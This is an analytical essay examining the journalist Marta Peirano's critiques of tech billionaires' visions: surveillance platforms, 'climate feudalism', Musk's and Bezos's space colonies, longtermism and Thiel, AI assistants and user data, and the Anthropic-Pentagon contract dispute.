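# Marta Peirano's critique of tech billionaires' visions of the future

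## Who Marta Peirano is and how she analyses technology

Marta Peirano (Madrid, 1975) is a Spanish journalist and essayist who writes about technology and power. She has a column in the daily El País, and her best-known books are *El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The enemy knows the system", 2019), about surveillance by internet companies, and *Contra el futuro* ("Against the future", 2022), about the climate crisis. She also criticises the futures promised by a few tech billionaires: Elon Musk's settlement on Mars, Jeff Bezos's habitats in orbit, Mark Zuckerberg's shared virtual world, and the machines of the AI companies. She sees them as projects that would give their owners more power. Her view grew out of a long career reporting on how networks work and who runs them.

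Peirano's first job was at Ariadna, the technology supplement of the newspaper El Mundo, according to Grupo BCC's *Marta Peirano*, a speakers' bureau profile. She then worked at the daily ADN, though accounts of her role differ. LABoral's *Marta Peirano* describes her as head of culture, CCCB Lab's *Marta Peirano* describes her as a founder of the paper, and Hay Festival's *Against climate feudalism* (2023) describes her as a co-founder of the paper's culture section. The first two descriptions probably arose from the third. In 2015 she joined the online newspaper eldiario.es, where she ran Culture and Technology and later became deputy editor.

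Alongside her newspaper work, she co-founded Cryptoparty Berlin, part of a movement whose volunteers teach ordinary people to encrypt their messages. In 2015 she published a cryptography manual for journalists and their sources, with a foreword by Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who had exposed mass surveillance two years earlier. Her TED talk that year addressed the question "Why would anyone watch me, if I am nobody?" She answered that phones collect data about everybody automatically, and that the next authoritarian government will already have that data available to it. According to Grupo BCC, the talk has been viewed more than four million times.

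Peirano told the podcast El hilo in March 2026 that people often call her a Luddite, which makes her laugh. Her father was an engineer, and she spent her early career among hackers and makers of free software (programs whose code anyone may read, change and share). So when she criticises Facebook or Amazon, she is comparing them with other technology she has seen work.

In an interview with Ramos (2023) for the Peruvian newspaper La República, Peirano said that "technology and power" concerns how people use technologies and infrastructure to exercise power over small or large groups. Her examples range from a husband or wife who spies on a partner and children to a government that watches its population and controls one group within it. By 2026 she was describing the subject more harshly, telling El hilo that it was the use of technology to watch, control, manipulate and destroy communities.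 The 2023 definition is more useful because it does not assume that the power is used for harm. It includes a state that tracks phones to find earthquake survivors, which the 2026 definition leaves out.

### The argument of *El enemigo conoce el sistema*

The 2019 book was in its sixth edition three months after publication, as Taube and Woznicki noted when they interviewed her in *Tackling Climate Change With Communal Technologies*. She took the title from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon advised designers to assume that the enemy will soon know the whole system, so that the system's safety never depends on secrecy. Peirano applies this advice to users, arguing that people cannot rely on the security, availability or goals of infrastructure they do not know, and that only a few companies know it today.

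In a reader's report on the book, Petronio lists its seven parts as addiction, infrastructures, surveillance, algorithm, revolution, the business model and manipulation. The argument is easier to follow if one starts with infrastructure, because the rest depends on it.

Every email and video travels through cables and data centres, and a handful of companies own much of this equipment. Peirano told Taube and Woznicki that the companies hide it both physically and mentally, behind "an interface of metaphors". Her usual example is the word "cloud", which makes people imagine data floating in the ether when it is actually stored on companies' computers in large buildings. She likens the cloud to an embassy because, she says, local authorities cannot enter the servers even when they have proof of crimes there. That goes too far, since police routinely get data from cloud companies by court order,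 though they seldom get to see how the system works.

Her numbers need similar care. In an interview with Moreno (2019) for the Spanish magazine La Marea, she called Amazon's shop a disguise for its real business, hosting other people's websites and services, and said that when she last checked Amazon hosted 46% of the Western world. She gave no source. The figure looks more like Amazon's share of the market for rented computing infrastructure, which is very large for one firm but much less than hosting nearly half of the Western internet.

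Platforms sit on top of the infrastructure. They are online services through which many people communicate or trade, and their owners set the rules and collect the data. Moreno asked whether social networks set out to create addiction. Peirano answered that they partly do, but that their designers' purpose is to extract data, and addiction is only a tool for this because people produce more data the longer they stay on the screen. If she is right, limits on screen time treat only a symptom, because a less addictive service could collect just as much data.

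She compares the result to the panopticon, the prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching them. The difference is that the companies work hard to make the surveillance seem banal, a small private matter between Facebook and you.

First, the data bring in money. Peirano told Moreno that the most valuable companies are all in the same business, surveillance or data extraction. This is a fair description of Google and Facebook, which depend on targeted advertising, but a poor one of Apple, which in 2019 earned most of its revenue by selling devices, or of Microsoft, which sold software and computing.

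The last step in her analysis is from knowing people to influencing them. On The Digital Deal Podcast, she explained that a politician with a toxic campaign used to need one message for the whole country, which could then argue in public about whether it was true. Now a campaign can use data to pick out individuals and tell each of them something different, while each believes that everybody got the same message. In her view, this concealment changes the nature of propaganda in a way that greater speed and reach would not, because neither the press nor the courts can answer a message they never see. According to the summary on Eurozine's *Marta Peirano*, her essay on Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns, argues that data-driven campaigners and election hackers both target the weakest link, whether a susceptible person or a voting machine in a swing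 state.

This step in Peirano's argument has the least support. Software lets a campaign hide its messages, but in these interviews she offers no measurement of whether the messages changed anybody's vote. Facebook also opened a public archive of political advertisements in 2018, which answers part of her complaint, though the archive does not cover the private WhatsApp and Telegram groups where she thinks most campaigning now happens.

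Peirano gave Moreno the example of wanting a camera, connected to face recognition, to guard the car in your garage. You can pay a security firm, or you can get Amazon's camera for four dollars, with the first eighty months free (her prices, clearly a joke). You choose Amazon's because it is cheaper. The camera is on your wall, but Amazon owns the system behind it and sets the terms, and you now rely on Amazon to protect your car. In return, Amazon sees whoever walks past and has you working for it unpaid, much as bloggers once filled Google's Blogger service with free writing. Once enough garages have one, Amazon has cameras on every corner. Peirano put the number at hundreds of billions, which would be at least two dozen for every person on Earth. That cannot be right, but the mechanism works with far fewer cameras.

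The buyers in this story give up data because of a low price and a fear of thieves, without being addicted to anything. Capturing attention, as Facebook does with endless scrolling, is therefore only one way to get data. The story also involves passers-by, who made no bargain.

The book also deals with governments. El hilo's host recalled that Peirano wrote in it about Microsoft workers who wanted the company to stop serving a government that was separating families at the border, and about motion detectors from the Vietnam War that were later used on the border with Mexico. Seven years later, she told him that industry was still merging with the state to do things it should not, and that this had not changed at all since Snowden's disclosures. But she said the infrastructure had spread from our pockets to our cities, and that AI now lets all of it run in real time.

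### From managing people to managing the climate

As early as 2019, Peirano told Moreno that *El enemigo conoce el sistema* was a book about climate change. She reasoned that global warming will displace masses of people and make borders fluid, which will give an advantage to whoever can track both crowds and individuals, perhaps to the point of managing finite resources such as water. She said that the companies see this as an opportunity and that the surveillance apparatus is being built in anticipation of it. She made the same point about the cloud to Taube and Woznicki, saying that the data industry developed it for its own use and is now extending it, with a different goal and a different design, to manage humans during the climate crisis.

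*Contra el futuro* starts from that contrast. Peirano told Pallarés (2022), also for La Marea, that the earlier book dealt with technologies for managing people and the new one with technologies for managing the climate. She found that the climate technologies already exist but we do not use them. She said she could have called the book "This is not a technical problem".

"In anticipation" is a strong claim about purpose. Advertising explains most of why the system was built, since Google and Facebook gathered data because advertisers paid for the results. But her argument doesn't depend on what the builders intended, because a system that learned to sort shoppers can also sort refugees.

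Accounts of Peirano's position also differ on whether existing technologies could help with the climate crisis. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, describes the book as arguing that the great technologies of our time cannot help, because their makers had another goal. A year earlier she had curated *(re)programming*, a series of eight streamed conversations for Aksioma, an art institute in Ljubljana. According to its concept text, powerful tools "could help us manage the climate emergency", but multinationals and foreign governments use them to manage us instead. Aksioma's version is more believable. Scientists run climate models in data centres much like those that serve advertisements. Peirano also admires the way every Uber car learns what one Uber car has learned, and would like environmental knowledge to spread like that. So the hardware is often not the obstacle. The goal set for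 it matters more, as does whether the people affected can change that goal.

If they cannot, the outcome is what she calls climate feudalism, a phrase that appears in the book's subtitle and that Hay Festival credits to her. Penguin Random House uses it alongside "disaster capitalism" without defining either, so its meaning has to be inferred from her interviews. She described to Pallarés, with Bezos's orbital homes in mind, an exclusive community of rich people and servants, closed to the billions of poor migrants whom climate change will produce. Together with her remark to Moreno about water, this suggests that the phrase means a warming world in which safety and the necessities of life belong to private owners, and everybody else serves them or stays outside. "Feudalism" may even be too mild a word, because a lord needed his peasants and owed them some protection, whereas the owners in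 Peirano's picture would mostly like to be rid of the rest of us.

### Four questions for a promised future

Peirano argues through examples and images, so any statement of her method is a reconstruction from her texts. Most of her analysis of promised futures addresses four questions: who would own the future being promised, who would come to depend on it, whom it would leave out, and what it draws attention away from.

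Her concern with ownership comes from her account of the cloud. She told Taube and Woznicki that "big dependency requires big sovereignty", meaning that people who rely on a system should be able to govern it. Her example was Puerto Rico, where, she said, thousands died because they relied on infrastructure that they did not own, know or legislate for. She was presumably referring to the 2017 hurricane. If so, the example is weak, because the electricity company whose grid collapsed was publicly owned.

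Myanmar is a better example for her argument. Facebook's Free Basics offered people there a limited set of online services without data charges, and Peirano said on The Digital Deal Podcast that this was pretty much all they had to communicate with. When disinformation against a minority spread through it, people had few ways to answer it outside Facebook. She asserted, but did not demonstrate, a clear correlation between the reach of Free Basics and the harm that such campaigns do. The case still shows why the questions have to stay separate, because exclusion was hardly the problem with a service offered to people who could not afford a data plan.

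Exclusion is central to climate feudalism. The question about attention comes most clearly from Aksioma's concept text, according to which tales of apocalypse, natural selection and space colonisation distract people from the urgent work of managing resources.

An obvious objection is that a promise could enrich its owner and trap its users and still be true. Amazon gains from the camera in the garage, but the camera may still catch the thief. Engineers and accountants have to judge whether a technology will work, and nobody can settle that by asking who profits.

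People make money from things they sincerely believe in, so profit alone does not prove motive. Telling belief from greed requires other evidence, such as internal documents or what a company's owner did when profit and principle conflicted. Peirano often infers motive without such evidence. She told Taube and Woznicki that tech companies' metaphors are a deliberate substitution, meant to conceal the systems' true goals of data extraction, mass manipulation and, increasingly, population control. Anyone can check the claim about data extraction against the companies' accounts, but proving an intention to conceal would require a witness or an internal document.

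She has supplied a counterexample herself. In 2026 she told El hilo how Anthropic, an AI company, had refused to let the Pentagon drop two restrictions from its contract, and she described this as a company putting the brakes on a government. A cynic could argue that Anthropic gained from this too, perhaps in reputation or recruits. But inferring motive from gain is unreliable, because one can find a gain behind almost any action.

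The four questions can only show who would hold power, and who would need their permission, if the promise came true. The answer holds even when the promoter is sincere and the machine works. Peirano's better arguments have this form. In the same interview, she complained that resources are now so concentrated that one individual with one company can take on projects that once needed a state, such as going to the Moon, although nobody elected him and no parliament has to weigh his decisions first.

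## Space colonies and appeals to the distant future

Musk and Bezos own the two best-known private rocket companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, and both say the rockets serve a much larger goal. Musk wants a city on Mars that could survive if ships from Earth stopped coming. He has suggested that a million people may live there by 2050, according to Globeistan's *A skeptical look at grand designs for the future*. The city would be a backup for humanity, because he expects "some eventual extinction event" to wipe out human life on Earth, according to The Nation's *The Case for Staying on Earth*. He has also used this goal to defend his wealth, writing on Twitter in 2021 that he was accumulating resources to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", according to Jacobin's *We Don't Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021).

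Bezos would rather live in orbit than on another planet. The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, traces his vision to the physicist Gerard K. O'Neill, whose plans for huge space settlements impressed Bezos when he was a high school student in Florida in the early 1980s. O'Neill's habitats would spin to imitate gravity and be built with materials from the Moon and the asteroids. Bezos hopes that a trillion people will eventually live this way. *Facing Space-Based Reality*, an article in Splice Today, quotes his line that this would be enough for "1,000 Mozarts and 1,000 Einsteins". He worries less about extinction than about limits to growth. In a 2019 speech he argued that if energy use keeps growing by a few percent a year, within a few hundred years people would have to cover the whole Earth with solar panels. They would then have to ration energy or get it elsewhere.

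Neither plan is close to being carried out. Earth and Mars line up for a practical journey about once every 26 months, which leaves about eleven departures before 2050. Delivering a million people would mean sending some 90,000 at each departure, in 900 ships with a hundred passengers each. Births on Mars would reduce the number of passengers needed, but nobody knows whether a pregnancy would go normally in Martian gravity. In early 2026 SpaceX was still making experimental flights of Starship, the reusable rocket it intends for the trip, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk advirtió que la Tierra será inhabitable en el futuro*. That February Musk announced that the company had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which he thought possible in under ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty.

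Blue Origin is even further from its goal. Its large rocket, New Glenn, first reached orbit in January 2025. Bezos also planned a station in low orbit called Orbital Reef, with room for about ten people, which UNAM, Mexico's national university, describes as an office zone. Humanity would need about 240 years to reach a trillion people if it grew by 2% a year, about as fast as in the 1960s. There are also fewer enthusiasts than there used to be. The Space Review reported that student groups gave most of the talks on settlements at a recent conference. The organisers' predecessors had hoped to be living in orbit by 1995.

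### Getting away from everybody else

Peirano objects to both plans in *Contra el futuro*. Interviewing her in June 2022, Pallarés summed up the book as claiming that Musk and Bezos are competing to be rid of humanity, not to save it. Peirano replied that the book is a rebellion against this future, in which a handful of millionaires live in gated communities in the stratosphere. She said the men are selling us climate feudalism, servants included, and obviously not a life on Mars. She said this future attracts them because it offers safety from revolution, their greatest fear, and described it as a future without a guillotine. Being "rid of humanity" therefore seems to mean moving out of its reach, and she doesn't accuse them of wanting anybody dead.

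She added that this life appeals to Bezos because people would depend on technology for everything. Whether or not that is his reason, settlers would certainly be dependent. Splice Today says those on Mars would face radiation, toxic dust, cold, low gravity and air so thin that saliva would boil off an astronaut's tongue. They would need manufactured air and couldn't go outside if they fell out with the owner of the supply, whereas Amazon's customers can shop elsewhere. The argument applies equally to Musk.

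This argument is about ownership rather than space, though. Residents of a publicly run habitat would depend on machines just as much, but they might be able to vote out the people in charge of them. Jacobin's article takes this position, endorsing Musk's dream of a humanity on several planets but arguing that only the public sector could carry out a project lasting many generations. Peirano is more hostile to the idea of settling other planets.

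Her explanation in terms of fear is much weaker. Bezos was born in 1964 and Musk in 1971, so a habitat that might be ready for their distant descendants would not protect either of them from a mob. It would not be comfortable either, since people on Mars would probably live underground and rarely see the sky. Musk himself has called the first journey "really very dangerous". The servants staffing a sealed colony would also run its air supply, so it seems a poor place to hide from a revolution.

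Rich people who want a refuge can buy one on Earth. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) lists possible refuges, including Peter Thiel's retreat in New Zealand, Richard Branson's hurricane-proof island and Bezos's 400,000 acres in Texas. It also repeats an estimate by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have bought "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker. This is better evidence than the rockets for the fear that Peirano describes, but it is still mixed. Bezos's land in Texas contains Blue Origin's launch site, which is enough to explain why he owns it. In 2022 a New Zealand district council refused Thiel permission to build the lodge he wanted there.

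The Nation gives a projected fare to Mars of $200,000 once engineers have solved the technical problems. That is about half the price of a typical American house, so a middle-class family could sell their home and go, but a farmer whose land has dried out could not. Musk wrote in 2020 that people without money would be able to get loans, and that there would be plenty of jobs on Mars. UNAM summarises an article whose author imagines that this could lead to the company keeping indebted settlers in servitude by contract, with no human rights, not even over their own bodies. This dystopian scenario is another critic's, and SpaceX has announced nothing of the kind. But it makes the servants in Peirano's picture easier to believe in, because a worker who owes the company for the trip and needs its ship to leave has very little bargaining power.

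Her figure of billions of climate migrants is too high. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that climate change could force up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050, not counting those who cross borders. Her argument about exclusion holds even with the smaller figure. A Mars colony of a million people would house about one in 8,000 of those alive today, so even if it succeeded completely, it would leave out nearly everyone displaced by climate change.

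### Too many people or too few

Peirano told Pallarés that the main premise of conquering the stars is that the Earth is becoming too small for us. She found it paradoxical that the two men competing to be the richest in the world think the planet has too many people while they travel by private jet. She said the Earth has room for everyone alive now and everyone who will be born in the coming years, but not for more Jeff Bezoses.

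Peirano is wrong about what Musk and Bezos think. In December 2021, six months before the interview, Musk said publicly that low birth rates were among the biggest risks to civilisation. In August 2022 he called population collapse a much bigger risk than global warming. Bezos wants more people too. UNAM's *Leave the Billionaires in Space* describes his orbital plans as a way for the population to grow by up to a trillion without affecting the planet. According to Globeistan, the technology investor Marc Andreessen also believes in a much larger population, and thinks Earth alone could easily support 50 billion people.

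This weakens the claim that they are competing to be rid of humanity, since a man who hopes for a trillion human beings doesn't obviously want to be rid of them. He might want more people in general and still prefer to live far from the poor ones, but Peirano would need separate evidence for that.

Her premise partly applies to Bezos, who thinks the Earth is too small for continued growth in energy use, though not for the number of people now on it. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If that is roughly right, energy use can keep growing for centuries only if each person uses far more than today. Peirano's joke about the shortage of room for Bezoses is then a serious reply to him, because the limit he describes comes from how much people consume.

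Bezos would answer that he doesn't want anybody to make do with less, and that poor countries need much more energy than they have. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify building space colonies. Supplying ten billion people with a decent amount of energy is a problem for this century, and his calculation about solar panels concerns a limit several centuries away. Someone can accept that calculation and still think the climate should come first.

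Peirano's points about dependence and exclusion still hold without the population premise. Her point about inequality is arguably stronger without it, because it no longer relies on a view the two men don't have.

### Who would govern Mars

If the colonies are meant as an escape from revolution, they should also be an escape from government, which can tax and regulate billionaires without a revolution. From the first public trial of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in 2020, its terms of service asked customers to recognise Mars as "a free planet" where no government on Earth has authority or sovereignty. Settlers would resolve disputes there through principles of self-government that they would establish when they arrived. Musk has repeatedly said that Starlink's revenue serves the goal of making humans multiplanetary, according to Stranger's Guide's *Colonizing Mars*, which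 cites a revenue forecast of $6.6 billion for 2024.

International law supports only a small part of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States has ratified, bars any country from claiming Mars as its territory, so the clause is right that no government is sovereign there. But the treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise them. A state also keeps jurisdiction over any spacecraft on its register and over the people aboard. SpaceX is an American company, so American law would still apply to its ships on Mars. A contract between an internet provider and its customers cannot change that, because the United States is not a party to it.

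The clause in the broadband contract therefore has almost no legal force. It could be a joke or a lawyer's placeholder, so inferring Musk's motives from it requires caution. But Thiel, an early investor in SpaceX, has given some support to the more serious reading. In June 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that Mars had been a political project for Musk, a way of building an alternative. Thiel said Musk stopped believing in it in 2024, when he concluded that the American government would follow him there. This account is second-hand, and Thiel has his own politics to promote. If he is right, Peirano correctly identified a wish to escape public authority, though Musk has since decided that going to Mars would not achieve it.

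Enforcement would be harder than the treaty suggests. The nearest court would be at least half a year's travel away, and its officers would probably have to travel on a SpaceX ship. Whoever controlled the oxygen and the return flights would have more power over settlers than a regulator in Washington. So although Mars is not beyond the law under the treaty, the worry that settlers would depend on whoever ran the colony remains.

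Starlink already creates some of that dependence here on Earth. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend its coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in an attack on the Russian fleet. Even if he chose well, a private owner was deciding what an army at war could do, with a network that he says exists to fund his plans for Mars.

### Longtermism and Thiel's Antichrist

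Many critics connect the space plans to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Peirano did not make this connection in her interview with Pallarés. The argument comes mainly from the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who wrote the Current Affairs essay. Torres asks why some rich people seem relaxed about climate change. They may expect to buy their way to safety, hence the list of bunkers, but Torres thinks longtermism is the deeper reason.

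By this reasoning, if the future could hold a quadrillion lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a billion of them on average. A disaster that kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover can look small by comparison. Climate change may well be such a disaster, and a colony that preserved the species would seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

Longtermists have answered their critics. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Torres misrepresents their view. *The importance of the distant future*, a paper in Spanish, considers problems such as uncertainty about the long term and the difficulty of representing people who do not exist yet, and concludes that none is a decisive reason to reject longtermism.

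A more specific reply to the case for space colonies draws on *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work helped to found longtermism. Bostrom compared the value of settling space sooner with the value of surviving to settle it at all. On his utilitarian assumptions, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepts this calculation has no reason to hurry to Mars for the sake of the extra people who could live if space were settled sooner.

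The case for a backup is different, because a colony might itself reduce the risk. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, criticises The Economist for dismissing Musk's version of it. A city on Mars would help against an asteroid, but only once it could survive without supplies from Earth. It would help much less against a war between the two planets or a disease carried by passengers. *Risks of space colonization*, a paper that UNAM also summarises, lists among the dangers of settlement the possibility that tackling existing risks may be a more effective way to a good future. The paper starts from concern for the distant future, and this point is close to Peirano's complaint that space colonisation distracts people from managing the resources they have.

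Longtermists have closer ties to billionaires than they would like. Musk has donated to Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, and in 2022 he called a book by William MacAskill, another leading longtermist, a close match for his own philosophy. The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, committed fourteen million dollars to MacAskill's main organisation while he was advising the fund. These ties show that rich men found the ideas attractive and paid for some of the work, but not that the ideas require private space companies.

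Torres includes longtermism in TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), these ideologies have won over many influential people in technology by casting them as humanity's heroic saviours. Common Dreams' *Big Tech Authoritarianism* presents Thiel as a main promoter of a single ideology that dominates the thinking of Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and others.

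Thiel fits badly into any such group. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 he gave a series of closed-door lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. He expects this figure to come as "a great humanitarian", and he has named effective altruists as an example. *EA as Antichrist* reconstructs his argument that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but deliver a stagnant world state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. By this reasoning, people who want to restrain AI in the name of safety are doing the Antichrist's work, and many of them are longtermists.

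Thiel says much the same about environmentalists. D'Ancona reports in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* that Thiel has suggested the Antichrist might be somebody like the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes Thiel's Antichrist as a regulator of technology and the climate.

Bostrom's followers would accept a long delay to make the future safer, while Thiel thinks delay is the danger. Musk wants a second planet as insurance, and Bezos wants room to grow. A critic who attributes one creed to all of them will get some of them wrong, as Peirano did when she gave Musk and Bezos the same view of population.

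Peirano's questions about who owns a system and who depends on it apply to each man separately, even if the men share no creed. In Thiel's case, they lead to Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, rather than to space. Palantir sells software to armies, police forces and immigration authorities. The regulators Thiel warns against are among the few people who could limit how those customers use it.

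## The metaverse and the promises of AI leaders

According to Revista de la Universidad de México, Facebook renamed itself Meta on 28 October 2021 and made its goal the metaverse, a virtual world that people would enter through headsets and that Zuckerberg called an "embodied internet". The division that builds it lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025. When Ramos asked Peirano in November 2023 what future she expected for social networks, she talked about ChatGPT and didn't mention virtual worlds.

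### From platforms to assistants

Peirano told Ramos that the era of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter was ending and that ChatGPT's had begun. She described the new business as a more specialised form of platform capitalism, in which a company gives you a free or very cheap service that lets you do something you couldn't do before. In exchange, it keeps your data, learns everything you do and trades on that knowledge however it likes. ChatGPT also had a paid version by then, and she said its maker, OpenAI, kept the data of both paying and non-paying users.

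Paying for a personal account doesn't buy much privacy, because OpenAI may train its models on chats from both paid and free accounts unless users object. But users have been able to object since April 2023, half a year before the interview, and OpenAI excludes business customers' chats by default. "However it likes" was therefore too strong. The comparison with Facebook was also premature, because OpenAI was then funded by subscriptions, developers' fees and investors rather than advertising.

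Later events have strengthened the comparison. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see, though not in the European Union or Britain. OpenAI promises that advertisers won't see anybody's chats, but Facebook doesn't give advertisers its users' data either. It charges them for finding the right people. Privacy policies also change. Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats until 2025, when it began asking users to allow it, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years.

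Peirano also said that AI models are meant to become our interface for everything, from dealing with the bank to seeing the doctor to doing our jobs. She compared this to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that rules all the others. Her forecast of what the companies would try has held up well. In September 2025 OpenAI let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it introduced a health service to which users can connect their medical records. No assistant dominates yet, and several large companies are competing. But competition protects people only if they can switch, and an assistant that stores information about somebody's medical history, work and habits is harder to replace than a search engine.

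She also said that the earlier platforms had our communications, while assistants have our most intimate thoughts. In her view, people no longer need a million followers if a voice listens to them and knows who they are. She thought such a voice would appeal even more in an epidemic of loneliness, which she blamed on inequality and the platforms.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has conceded much of this. In July 2025 he said that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, and that the law doesn't protect those conversations as it does conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. That May, an American judge had ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit. OpenAI fought the order, which lasted until September. The danger Peirano describes can therefore exist even if a company's owner isn't greedy, because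 other people can demand the records it holds of somebody's thoughts.

Her last step was the most original, and I would call it the least certain were the evidence not so mixed.

Peirano expected that platforms would still know everything about us, but that we would lose the large groups in which people had met and organised social movements. Facebook's users were at least talking to each other, whereas somebody confiding in an assistant is alone with it. MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, published in 2025, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

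Political groups have survived so far. In September 2025, after protests brought down their government, young Nepalis used Discord, a group-chat platform, to organise and discuss who should lead the next one. Peirano herself thinks most campaigning now happens in WhatsApp and Telegram groups, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such groups are disappearing.

### The platforms kept growing

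Peirano expected legal action to end the large platforms. Google was on trial for anticompetitive practices, and prosecutors from 41 states were suing Meta for deliberately harming children's mental health. She was right about the lawsuits, but the end she expected did not follow. Meta's revenue rose from about $135 billion in 2023 to about $201 billion in 2025, while the number of people using at least one of its apps each day grew from 3.2 billion to nearly 3.6 billion.

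Google's antitrust case shows why a trial is a poor guide to a company's future. In August 2024 a judge ruled that the company had illegally protected its monopoly in search. A year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google.

Twitter comes closest to fitting the forecast. Musk bought it in 2022, renamed it X and lost many of its advertisers. He then merged it with xAI, his AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Twitter is no longer an independent company, but it is now part of one that also has an AI model and a rocket fleet. This outcome weakens Peirano's forecast but supports her complaint about concentration.

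The evidence better supports a narrower version of the forecast, in which people still open the apps but less to see each other. In 2025, defending itself in another competition case, Meta reported that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts from accounts that an algorithm had picked.

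### AI as a weapon

In March 2026, a month after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Peirano discussed war in an interview with El hilo and explained what an AI model adds to Palantir's software. Governments hold records as scans, recordings, maps and incompatible databases. Palantir makes them searchable in one place, which leaves officials with more material than their analysts can read. Claude, Anthropic's model, can read it as it arrives. She said that to seize a leader in a distant city, you would want data on the traffic lights, number plates, phones and payments in a few streets at once, without waiting a month for analysts.

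She believes that American forces used Claude in this way when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and again in Iran. Her certainty varied during the interview. She said that the government had acknowledged using Claude in both operations, but that people could only infer its exact role. Later she argued that officials had described real-time analysis, that only an AI model could do it, and that Claude was the only one they had.

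The middle premise is wrong if it refers to a language model like Claude. Armies combined live data from many sensors long before such models existed, and the Pentagon has used other kinds of AI to pick out objects in drone footage since 2017. The host cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon had used Claude in Venezuela. That report is better evidence that Claude played a part, but it doesn't show what part.

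Peirano also described how American immigration officers choose where to make raids. A Palantir tool called Elite draws heat maps of places where many people the government could deport are likely to be, such as a factory or a block with low rents. Officers detain the people who come out, then use face recognition on a phone to check whether they are on a list. Some turn out to be American citizens, whom Peirano compared to dolphins caught in nets meant for fish.

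Peirano said "we know" that Claude is part of this system, but offered no evidence. The partnership the host described, between Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon, was for defence and intelligence agencies, which don't include the immigration police. Her description of the raids doesn't depend on Claude's involvement, however, because a heat map and a face-recognition app are enough for citizens to be caught up in them.

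Peirano thinks citizens would have become targets anyway. She calls this the boomerang effect, in which a technology used to violate rights abroad is later used to violate them at home, first against minorities and then against more and more people. In her words, "the crime does not define the victim, it defines the perpetrator". A government that gets used to treating foreigners as objects has changed its values and built the tools, so it needs only a new target. She added that Trump was giving the immigration police huge new detention centres and offices, and asked what these buildings would be for afterwards if he really deported the 14 million people he had promised to deport.

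That question has an innocent answer, which is that people keep migrating, so an enforcement agency never finishes its work. Her claim that the boomerang has "always" come back is also too strong. The United States has killed people abroad with armed drones for a quarter of a century, but never at home. Surveillance supports her claim better than drone killing does, because the same camera or database works on anybody and a government can extend its use with little public notice.

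El hilo's host, not Peirano, said that Latin Americans have more reason to be afraid because their lives are worth less to the military power building these tools. One detail of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports him. Anthropic insisted on a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but not of Venezuelans or Mexicans.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began with Anthropic's contract, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of American citizens or for lethal autonomous weapons. Peirano placed the contract in 2025 under Joe Biden, but Trump was president when the Pentagon awarded it in July of that year. The Pentagon gave similar contracts to OpenAI, Google and xAI. When officials wanted the two restrictions removed, Anthropic refused.

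Peirano said that the government then made two contradictory threats against Anthropic. It could use a Cold War law to compel the company to work for it, or it could declare the company a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for companies tied to hostile states. She called this extortion. The first threat implied that the government needed Anthropic enough to force it to cooperate, and the second that Anthropic was too dangerous to be allowed near government equipment. Officials might answer that a supplier can be both necessary and dangerous, because relying heavily on a company that may refuse is itself a risk. That would explain wanting a different supplier, but not banning Anthropic.

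The government chose the ban, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

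Peirano concluded more generally from the quarrel that an AI company shares responsibility for whatever a government does with the technology it sells. She argued that a state can buy a tank or a helicopter and take it wherever it likes, but an AI model is a service that usually runs on computers outside "the state's garage". The government therefore can't use it to spy or kill on a large scale unless the company knowingly takes part. She saw in this an unlikely chance for technology companies to agree not to take part.

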